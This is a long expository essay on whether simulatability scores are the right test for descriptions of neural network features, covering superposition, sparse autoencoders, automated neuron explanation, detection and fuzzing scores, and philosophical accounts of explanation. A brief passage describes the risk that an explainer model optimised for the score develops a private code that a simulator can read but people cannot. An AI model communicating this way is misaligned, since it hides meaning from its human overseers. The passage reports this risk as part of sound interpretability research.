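# Is simulatability the right criterion for explaining a neural network feature?

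## What a feature is and what there is to explain about it

Simulatability measures how well an explanation of a machine-learning system lets someone predict what the system will do. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use a version of this test to grade short descriptions of features, their name for a network's internal parts. A description might read "active on full stops", and its grade reflects how well someone with only that phrase can predict when the feature is active on new text. Researchers disagree about how much a good grade matters. Some of the disagreement is about explanation in general, but much of it comes from the word "feature" and the different things one might want to know about a feature.

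### Neurons and directions

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers, each containing many small units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, applies a simple function to the sum (often one that turns anything negative into zero) and passes on the result, which is called the neuron's activation on that input. A layer's activation is the list of its neurons' activations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Each token gets its own list of numbers at each layer. Training adjusts the weights over billions of tokens to improve the model's predictions. Nobody decides what each neuron does, because people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

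One obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. This sometimes works, as with the curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites. In language models it usually fails, because the inputs have nothing obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that is active for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

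The leading account of why they exist is geometrical. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons. Its activation is then a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 axes, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights $v$ over all the axes, and the activation of the direction is the weighted sum

$$a_v = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_n v_n ,$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Only 512 directions can stand at exact right angles to one another, but far more will fit if nearly right angles are good enough. A network could therefore give each useful property of its input a direction of its own and hold more properties than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The price is interference, since activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours,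 but if each property is rare, two of them seldom turn up together and the price stays low. In one of their toy networks, which had to squeeze five properties into two dimensions, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others when the properties were common, and began to pack in extra ones when they were rare. Any one neuron's axis then lies partly along many directions, so the neuron is active for many unrelated things.

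Superposition is well established in toy networks. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues show that neurons can become polysemantic without it, using a network with one neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common cues, A to D, each determine a different next token. If the neuron is on for cue A alone, the network can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training is designed to reduce) of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training favours a neuron with two unrelated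 meanings even though nothing is in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions, somebody has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large set of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset and $f_i(h)$, which the autoencoder computes from $h$, is the activation of feature $i$. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the $f_i$. The second penalty drives most of these activations to zero on any given token, which is what "sparse" means. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and focused their analysis on a set of 4,096 features.

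These features differ from individual neurons. Anthropic's researchers later trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that for 82% of a random sample of these features, no neuron in the preceding layers correlated with the feature above 0.3. It also reports that 100 random features were significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. To measure this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write a description of each unit and then use it to predict activations it had not seen. Some of the evidence that SAE features are the right things to describe therefore depends on simulatability, and should carry less weight for anyone who doubts that test.

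The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two uses, one for a component inside the model (a neuron, a direction) and one for a property of the input (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several kinds of component called features, and traces the ambiguity to real disagreement about the level at which to study a network. For grading descriptions, a feature has to be the component, meaning a single neuron or a direction in activation space, treated as one unit to be explained. A description is meant to name the property of the input, and it may name the wrong one. Barez and colleagues define the term more narrowly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal bearing on it. Both are reasonable to want from a feature,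 but requiring them by definition would settle in advance much of what is in dispute, namely whether a unit whose activity one can predict also does what its description suggests.

### Four questions about one neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 to write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. In announcing the work, OpenAI illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. People would predict the same activations whichever explanation they believed.

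"On full stops" may be a perfectly good answer to the question of when the neuron is active. It is an input-side description, which states what makes the feature active. Such a description can still be wrong, and Bricken and colleagues ask that it hold up on varied data, including artificial examples made to break it.

What does the neuron's activity cause? Answering this takes an output-side description, a statement of what the feature does to the model's output, and the two stories now part company. A researcher can intervene, which means changing the activation from outside and watching what happens to the output. Ablation removes the activation; steering adds to it. If the neuron signals capitals, ablating it at a full stop should make a capitalised next word less likely. If it counts sentences, the next word should come out much as before, and the damage should appear later, say when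 the model has instructions to stop after three sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) draws the same line between two readings of a description. Read as an observation, it claims that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that refer to some concept. Read causally, it claims that the neuron carries the concept's influence through the model. (Many authors would add that a neuron represents something only if the model uses the information, a condition that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts.)

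Testing awkward inputs without intervening on the model gives only weak evidence about how the model uses the neuron. For example, the full stop in "Dr. Smith" comes before a capital but doesn't end a sentence, so if the neuron is inactive there, the sentence counter looks more likely. But the model might use a signal for real sentence endings to decide on capitals and handle titles some other way. If the neuron is active there, the model might still be counting sentences, but inaccurately, adding one at every "Dr." Awkward inputs show more precisely when the neuron is active, but we would still be guessing what the rest of the model does with the signal.

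One thing to explain is the upstream computation that produces the neuron's activity. The neuron could simply activate whenever the current token is a full stop. Or earlier layers could detect where a sentence ends, using the full stop as one of several cues. These two mechanisms would produce almost the same activity on ordinary prose, but they would differ on decimals, abbreviations and text without punctuation. OpenAI acknowledged that its method did not address this computation, and that even a high-scoring description could therefore do very badly on texts unlike those used to test it, because it is "simply describing a correlation".

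We can also ask why training gave the model this neuron at all. A signal for capitals would improve predictions at nearly every sentence boundary in English text, whereas a sentence counter would help only where the number of sentences matters, so the two accounts also imply different training histories. The one-neuron calculation above is an explanation of this kind, since it accounts for a polysemantic neuron by what training rewards. Researchers look for these explanations by following a feature as it forms during training or by tracing a behaviour back to particular training documents. Barez and colleagues cover the two approaches in separate chapters of their survey.

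The answers do constrain one another. A neuron that is active only on Korean text can't have much effect on an English sonnet, and a feature that training has kept probably does something. Bricken and colleagues require that a feature's downstream effects be consistent with the explanation of when it is active. But this requirement is loose enough that both accounts of the full-stop neuron meet it.

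### From predicting a model to predicting a feature

Simulatability started out as a property of whole models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) used the word for the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once and could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. Small models meet this standard and large ones don't, whatever their type, so a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Someone who can carry out the whole computation can also predict the output, but only as a by-product of following the mechanism.

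In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) dropped that requirement, proposing experiments in which it doesn't matter how people arrive at their answers. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change in the input to alter it. Doshi-Velez and Kim classed these experiments as simplified tasks, to be used when a trial in the real application, such as doctors making diagnoses, is too hard or too expensive. They listed as an open problem which simplified tasks are good substitutes for which real ones.

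Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They called a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they valued this because it "indicates that a person understands why" the model gives its outputs. Later practice relies on this inference from prediction to understanding. Their subjects, 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, studied examples of a model's predictions, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations attached, and predicted once more. The researchers balanced the cases between the model's right and wrong answers so that knowing the true answer would not help. Of five explanation methods, one raised accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, and another raised it by about 9.5 points on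 the counterfactual test. The rest had no clear effect, and the subjects' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

Human subjects are slow and expensive, so researchers began to replace them with models. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, trained a second model to imitate the one being explained, with and without explanations, and used the difference in accuracy as the score. ("Input feature" there means a piece of the input text, another sense of "feature".) *ConSim* (2025) used a general-purpose language model as the simulator. The simulator still had to predict the original model's output, which it could sometimes do without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave the simulator only a description of the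 task and the names of the classes, with no explanation and no examples of the model's behaviour. It scored above 0.7 on several datasets where always giving the true answer would have earned 0.5. Adding explanations usually changed little. When the researchers hid the class names to prevent guessing, the best-scoring "explanation" merely named the predicted class.

Bills and colleagues applied the simulatability test to individual neurons. A language model receives a description of a neuron and predicts its activations on a text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the score to select explanations as well as grade them, by searching for the description whose simulated activations correlate best with the true ones.

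The loophole that Poché and colleagues found is much narrower for features, since a simulator without a description can hardly know which of thousands of features to predict. Two other changes matter more. First, the predictor is now usually a language model, so a good score no longer shows that any person has understood anything. Second, it predicts a feature's activation, which is an intermediate step, rather than the model's outputs. Someone who can predict a whole model's outputs at least knows how it behaves, which is what most people ultimately care about. Someone who can predict an activation perfectly still can't tell what the model will output without also knowing what the activation does. The feature-level test is closer to what Lipton called decomposability, the property that each part of a model has its own intuitive explanation, which he treated as separate from simulatability.

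### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

Simulatability could be sufficient for a good explanation, necessary for one, or neither, with a high score being only evidence that a description is good. If it is sufficient, "active on full stops" already explains the neuron, and the explanation need not address the choice between capitals and counting. If it is necessary, no description is good unless it allows someone to predict the activations. This is open to doubt, because Elhage and colleagues mention neurons that help to produce certain words, and a true statement of which words such a neuron promotes may give little idea of the inputs that activate it. If a high score is only evidence, we have to ask how strong that evidence is and which of the four questions it helps answer.

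What people think there is to explain about a feature depends on what they think an explanation is, and that disagreement is older than neural networks. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted in passing that some researchers treat explanations as something like logical proofs and others as accounts of a mechanism. Four views matter for features. On the predictive view, a description explains a feature to the extent that it yields correct predictions about the feature's activity on new inputs. On the causal-mechanistic view, explaining a feature means using interventions to find out what produces its activity and what that activity changes in the computation. Unificationists hold that an explanation brings many facts under few patterns, so they would judge a description by how much it connects across features, inputs and models. Pragmatists deny that one standard suits all purposes. They judge a description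 by whether it answers the question of the person using it, who might be an auditor looking for a hidden objective or an engineer trying to remove a behaviour.

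## The case for prediction as the test

The predictive view is the easiest of the four to turn into a measurement, and much of the field uses that measurement without necessarily holding the view. The usual version comes from Bills and colleagues, who wanted a description of every neuron in a language model. That meant more descriptions than people could possibly check by hand, so the checking had to be automated too.

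### Explaining, simulating and comparing

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes from an academic interpretability lab, describes the procedure, which involves three models. The subject model is the one being studied, in this case the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. An explainer writes the descriptions, and a simulator makes predictions from them. GPT-4 was used for both. The researchers ran the subject model on 50,000 texts, recorded the activations, and selected the texts that activated each neuron most, because GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from these than from random ones.

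Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the procedure in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. The explainer, GPT-4, saw five 64-token excerpts with an activation beside each token. The researchers had set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. For neurons active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt listed only the non-zero activations, so that GPT-4 would not have to find a pattern in long runs of zeros. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase saying what the neuron seemed to respond to.

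The simulator never sees the real activations. It receives the description and some new excerpts, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, taken over all the tokens in all the excerpts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

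Here $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose that the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and that the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both series average 2. The products of the deviations add up to 60 and the squared deviations to 48 and 80, so the score is $60/\sqrt{48 \times 80}$, or about 0.97. The score is high even though the simulator missed the weak activation on the last token. Other mistakes lower the score more. If the simulator had also predicted 10 on the second token, the score would have been 0.53, and if it had put its only 10 there instead of on the third token, the score would have been −0.32. Predicting 5 instead of 10 on the third token would have left the score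 at 0.97, because correlation ignores scale. A description gets credit mostly for picking out the tokens on which the neuron is strongly active.

A description's score depends on the texts used to test it. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain hardly any activity to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore reported two scores, one from five random excerpts and one from a "top-and-random" mixture of five random excerpts and five that activate the neuron strongly. The mixture gives steadier scores but favours descriptions that fit strong activations. This bias matters more when weaker activations account for more of a neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in an image classifier by setting units to zero one at a time. On average, the 100 images (out of 50,000) that activated a unit most accounted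 for only about 1.5% of its total effect on the classifier's performance.

### Putting the predictions into the model

Bills and colleagues treated correlation as a stand-in for a more demanding test, the ablation score. The name is slightly misleading, since the test doesn't remove the neuron's activation but replaces it with the simulator's prediction. If the prediction is good, the model should carry on much as before. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

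$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]} .$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ stands for the model's predicted probabilities for the next token at each position in text $x$. The term $m(x, n = s(x))$ stands for those probabilities after the researchers overwrite neuron $n$ with the simulated values $s(x)$, and $m(x, n = \mu)$ for the probabilities after they overwrite it with its average activation $\mu$. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over positions, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts. The score is 1 if the simulation is perfect and 0 if it does no better than using the neuron's average. For example, if overwriting the neuron with its average shifts the output by 0.010 and overwriting it with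 the simulated values shifts it by 0.004, the score is 0.6.

The ablation score is attractive because it penalises an error only to the extent that the error changes the model's output. Correlation penalises a missed activation according to its size, whether or not it affects the output.

Even so, the ablation score tests predictions of activations, not claims about effects. The two accounts of the full-stop neuron predict the same activations, so they get the same ablation score. The intervention shows whether the predictions are close enough to preserve the model's behavior, but not how the neuron contributes to that behavior.

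OpenAI's researchers mostly used correlation because the ablation score takes a lot of compute and they found correlation a reasonable proxy for it. Oikarinen and Weng later reached a similar conclusion for image models, where the relationship between the two scores was roughly quadratic. Their best descriptions averaged 0.38 on correlation and 0.07 on ablation. The quadratic relationship isn't surprising, since a correlation of $r$ leaves a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the variance unexplained even after the best rescaling, which is about 86% at 0.38. So correlation looks like a fair way to rank descriptions, but the predictions from a description with a respectable correlation can still be a poor substitute for the neuron.

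### What happened when OpenAI ran it

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an average score of 0.16 for a sample of 400 neurons in the released data. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew. Human-written descriptions did better than GPT-4's. OpenAI also acknowledged that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many interesting ones.

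A low score has at least two possible causes. GPT-4 may have been bad at describing neurons or simulating them, or the neurons may have had no short description to find. An OpenAI experiment helps distinguish the two. The researchers started from a random direction in activation space and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. They then adjusted the direction to correlate better with those simulated activations, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons' scores in that layer, which averaged 0.147. The same kind of explainer and simulator could evidently do well on a suitable unit, so neurons themselves were a large part of the problem.

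The experiment showed that directions with high-scoring descriptions exist, at a time when researchers were turning to sparse autoencoders to find better units than neurons. It didn't show that the model uses these directions. The researchers had adjusted each direction to fit its description, and a direction chosen because it is easy to describe may have no special role in the model's computation.

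### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoders can produce millions of features for a single model, which made the compute needed for scoring a more serious problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) proposed tests that need less compute. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly every token, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. The paper therefore simplified the task by treating a description as a classifier that should separate the texts on which the feature is active from those on which it isn't.

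A classifier can fail by accepting false cases or by missing real ones. EleutherAI, the research group where most of this work took place, gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every real case (high recall) but also many false ones (low precision). The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't", although everything it picks out is a real case. A simulator using the broad description could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because a small set of test texts will seldom include many uses of "stop" where the feature is inactive.

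In detection, the scorer reads the description and a set of whole passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI's July 2024 version used twenty random passages that didn't activate it and fifty that did, with five from each tenth of the range between its weakest and strongest activations. The scorer received them in shuffled groups of five. It didn't have to identify which word was responsible.

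Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places according to the description. All seventy passages activated the feature. In fifty of them the marks were on the tokens that activated it, and in the other twenty they were on other tokens chosen at random. A description that names the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature may do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both. EleutherAI graded both tests by balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on positive and negative items, so a scorer that always says yes gets 0.5.

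Paulo and colleagues estimated what each test would cost with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, as the scorer and 100 passages per feature:

| Test | The scorer's task | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | Predict the activation on every token | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | The same, read off in a single pass | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens fit the description | $676 |
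| Detection | Judge whether a passage activates the feature | $588 |

The faster form of simulation requires probabilities that the companies selling the best models don't provide, so for many researchers the relevant comparison is with the first row. EleutherAI put the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The saving doesn't seem to reduce quality much. In EleutherAI's tests, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. Flaws in either the new tests or the old one could explain why the correlation isn't higher. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

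Simulation is still widely used. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, calls prediction of a feature's behaviour the most widespread automated way to evaluate descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng devised a version for image models, in which a model trained on pictures and captions estimates how likely an image is to contain the described concept, and researchers correlate those estimates with the unit's activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), *LINE* (2026) and *DUNE* (2026) all score descriptions this way. For language models, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compared simulation, detection and fuzzing in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), and found that a feature's score can depend heavily on which texts are in the sample. The tests that need less computation are now built into common tools. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features,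 runs fuzzing, and SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection.

*NeuronScope* (2026) uses the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out data to measure a description's "faithfulness". A description is faithful to a feature if it is true of the role the feature plays in the model's computation, and the correlation measures this only if that role consists entirely of being active on the right inputs. The usage shows how easily a way of measuring descriptions can become a view about what makes them correct.

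### What prediction has in its favour

People are good at finding something in common among five texts, and reading a neuron's top examples gives them no way to tell whether the pattern they found is real. Predictions on new texts can be wrong, and most of OpenAI's were. Few interpretability methods have produced such a large and public negative result about themselves. Subjective judgement is a doubtful substitute, since Hase and Bansal's subjects could not tell which explanations were helping them.

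The score also depends on what the description says. Chen tested this by swapping descriptions among OpenAI's 400 neurons, using a newer commercial model as the simulator. The average score fell from 0.197 with the right descriptions to 0.017 with the wrong ones. With an open model of 8 billion parameters, tested on features of a sparse autoencoder, the score fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Even the scores with the right descriptions are low, and Chen also found that some rules that ignore the description can beat published scorers on the standard test sets. But swapping descriptions doesn't change the texts or the simulator, so the drop has to come from the content of the descriptions.

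The test also lets people who disagree about explanation work together. Whether a set of predictions correlates with a set of activations at 0.97 is a matter of arithmetic, and a researcher who thinks that explanations must cite causes will get the same number as one who doesn't. Nor does it matter who wrote the description or what form it takes. Oikarinen and Weng took advantage of this. They described units in image classifiers by weighted lists of concepts instead of single phrases, and predicted a unit's activation as

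$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x) ,$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. One unit turned out to be active on snow and skiing at high levels and on dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that looked only at its strongest activations had missed the dogs. Across the second-to-last layer of one classifier, the weighted lists averaged a correlation of 0.38, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method. Without a common test, it would have been hard to say whether the lists were better descriptions or just longer ones.

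This neutrality applies only to computing the score, which requires no theory of explanation. Concluding from a high score that a description is a good explanation does require one, so someone can accept every number above and still deny that any of the neurons has an explanation.

Finally, a score gives researchers something to improve. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, checking the neuron's activations on them, and revising the description. Larger explainers also helped, as did training the subject model with a different activation function. EleutherAI learned from detection and fuzzing that descriptions written only from a feature's top examples tend to be too narrow, and that sampling from the whole range of activations works better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to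 describe that model's own features, using existing descriptions as the training targets. On features it had not seen in training, its descriptions averaged a simulation score of 0.456, compared with 0.433 for the existing descriptions of the same features.

Optimising a score can raise it without improving what it was supposed to measure. The particular danger here is a private code, in which the explainer writes something that the simulator can use but a person would find meaningless or misread. OpenAI's researchers looked into this and found that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models as explainer and simulator, because a model that misunderstands a concept when writing the description may misunderstand it in the same way when reading it, and so get the predictions right.

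### Hempel's thesis

The arguments so far support prediction as a useful test, and a critic of the predictive view could accept nearly all of them. The argument that successful prediction is more central to explanation comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to derive a statement of it from general laws and the particular circumstances. On this account, a prediction is the same kind of derivation and differs only in what we know beforehand. We explain an event when we already know it happened and look for the premises, and we predict it when we have the premises first and derive the event from them.

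The simulation test fits this pattern well. The description supplies the generalisation (this neuron is active on full stops), the text supplies the circumstances (the twelfth token is a full stop), and the conclusion is that the neuron is active at the twelfth token. The researchers recorded the activation before the simulator predicted it, but this makes no difference on Hempel's account, which depends on the logical relation between premises and conclusion. Hempel later also allowed statistical laws that made the event highly probable. This would admit descriptions that are right most of the time, but not one that scores 0.16.

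Hempel's own version of the thesis was more cautious than its reputation. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if we had had it in time, but he left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Most of the famous counterexamples are aimed at this second claim and involve predictions that get the causes wrong or leave them out.

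If the first half is right, simulatability is necessary. A description that explains why a neuron is active on some inputs and not others must let someone predict when it will be active, so a low score counts against the description unless the simulator is at fault. Only the second half would make simulatability sufficient, so that a description that predicts the neuron's activity also explains it. Filtering out low-scoring descriptions therefore has better philosophical support than trusting high-scoring ones.

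Even the first half covers only explanations of the neuron's activity, because Hempel's thesis ties an explanation to predictions of the thing it explains. A description of what the neuron does to the output has to predict the output instead. Hempel also thought that a generalisation could not explain its instances if it was true only by accident; it had to be a law. A generalisation about one neuron in one network is at best a very local law, and whether it is a law at all depends on whether it would still hold for texts quite unlike those in the test.

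### The limits OpenAI stated

OpenAI acknowledged that its descriptions covered only the correlation between a neuron's activity and the input text, not the mechanism or downstream effects, and that they might fail on unfamiliar texts. It added that some neurons may have no short description because they respond to many different things or to a concept people have no word for.

A defender of prediction can reasonably answer the worry about unfamiliar texts by testing descriptions on them. The test need not be limited to ordinary web pages, and a description that still predicts the feature's activations on deliberately awkward examples does more than summarize the original sample.

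Downstream effects are harder to accommodate. One could ask the simulator to predict how changing the activation would affect the output, and Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring is a step in that direction. This would still be a predictive test, but it would test predictions of the feature's effects rather than its activations, and a description might pass either test and fail the other.

The mechanism is even harder to identify. More varied texts may separate two upstream computations that look alike on ordinary prose, but only by revealing a difference in when the neuron is active. The resulting description is more accurate about when the neuron is active, but it still leaves out the computation behind that activity. OpenAI's longer-term aim was to explain whole circuits, which are groups of neurons and other components that carry out a complex behaviour together. An explanation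 of a circuit has to cover how one component's activity changes another's, and simulation scores for individual components do not test that.

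## The causal and mechanistic case

Hempel held that explaining an event and predicting it took the same derivation from laws and circumstances. The best-known counterexamples are derivations that predict an event well without explaining it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives this one: the barometer is falling rapidly; whenever the barometer falls rapidly, a storm is approaching; therefore a storm is approaching. The derivation predicts the storm, but the barometer doesn't explain it. The usual diagnosis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* follows, is that air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and the reading has no effect on the weather.

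Another objection is that a sound deduction from laws can fail to explain its conclusion. When the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$. The same equation gives $h = s\tan\theta$, so from a ten-metre shadow with the sun at 45° we can deduce that the pole is ten metres high. Both deductions rest on the same laws of optics, but only the deduction of the shadow's length explains anything. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, attributed this difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Hempel replied that such cases raise only pragmatic issues, because the odd derivations are still explanations, just not useful ones. Few later philosophers have been satisfied with this reply.

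The flagpole problem is less serious for neural networks, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones while a model processes a token. The barometer problem is serious, because all the features in a layer depend on the same text. Two of them may rise and fall together without either affecting the other, and a feature may be active whenever the model gives a certain answer without contributing to that answer.

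### Effects and routes

In the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, known as interventionism, $C$ causes $E$, roughly, if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$. For example, someone who suspects that a barometer causes storms can push its needle down by hand and watch the sky. An explanation of $E$ shows how $E$ would have differed if its causes had been different, which Woodward (1997) describes as answering "what if things had been different" questions. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant without them either.

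The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing a value and setting it. Let $X$ be the barometer reading and $Y$ the arrival of a storm. Then

$$P(Y \mid X = \text{low}) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = \text{low})) = P(Y).$$

Suppose storms follow 10% of all days but 60% of days with a low barometer reading. If someone forces the needle down on randomly chosen days, storms will still follow 10% of them. A simulation score, like the 60% figure, is based only on observation. It measures how well a description fits activations that the model produced without intervention.

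Woodward's version of the account specifies four conditions that an intervention, such as pushing the needle, must meet to be a fair test. The intervention must take over completely from the usual causes of $X$. It must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, as happens when patients recover because they expect a pill to work. It must not depend on anything else that influences $Y$, so the experimenter mustn't check the air pressure before deciding where to put the needle. And it must leave the other causes of $Y$ as they were. Researchers who study networks can meet the first condition more easily than almost any other scientists, because they can overwrite a number, but the second is harder to meet.

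An interventionist can be content with knowing that $C$ makes a difference to $E$, but a mechanist also asks how. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In their example from neuroscience, one nerve cell releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and so change its voltage. The entities here include the molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. If we write a mechanism as $A \to B \to C$, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for.

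An explanation can meet the interventionist standard without meeting the mechanist one. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery, which answers an interventionist's what-if question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out, it doesn't reveal the drug's mechanism of action. Similarly, if ablating the neuron that is active on full stops makes capitalised next words less likely, an interventionist has learned something explanatory about the neuron. A mechanist will still want to know which later components use its activation and how they affect the probabilities of capitalised tokens.

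Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver has argued that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane, was only a sketch because it left out the molecules that open and close them. Others think that omitting detail can improve an explanation. Neural networks complicate this dispute because the weights and the rules for combining them already describe every step from input to output, yet nobody regards the complete list of multiplications as an explanation of why a model output "Austin". Mechanists therefore have to find larger parts whose activities people can follow, and features are the leading candidates.

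In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability so that a valid explanation must identify a continuous, step-by-step chain of causes rather than a statistical correlation. By this definition, an input-side description doesn't qualify on its own, however well it scores.

### A barometer inside a network

Two hypothetical features both have an activation of 8 wherever a text mentions Texas and 0 everywhere else. Later layers read the first and raise the probability of "Austin" when the next word should be a capital city. No later layer reads the second. An explainer given the same activations on the same texts has no basis for distinguishing the features, so it describes both as "mentions of Texas". A simulator then makes the same predictions for both, and their simulation scores are identical. Testing on more texts, or harder ones, wouldn't help,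 because the features' activations are the same by construction. Ablation does distinguish them, since removing the first makes "Austin" less likely while removing the second leaves the output unchanged.

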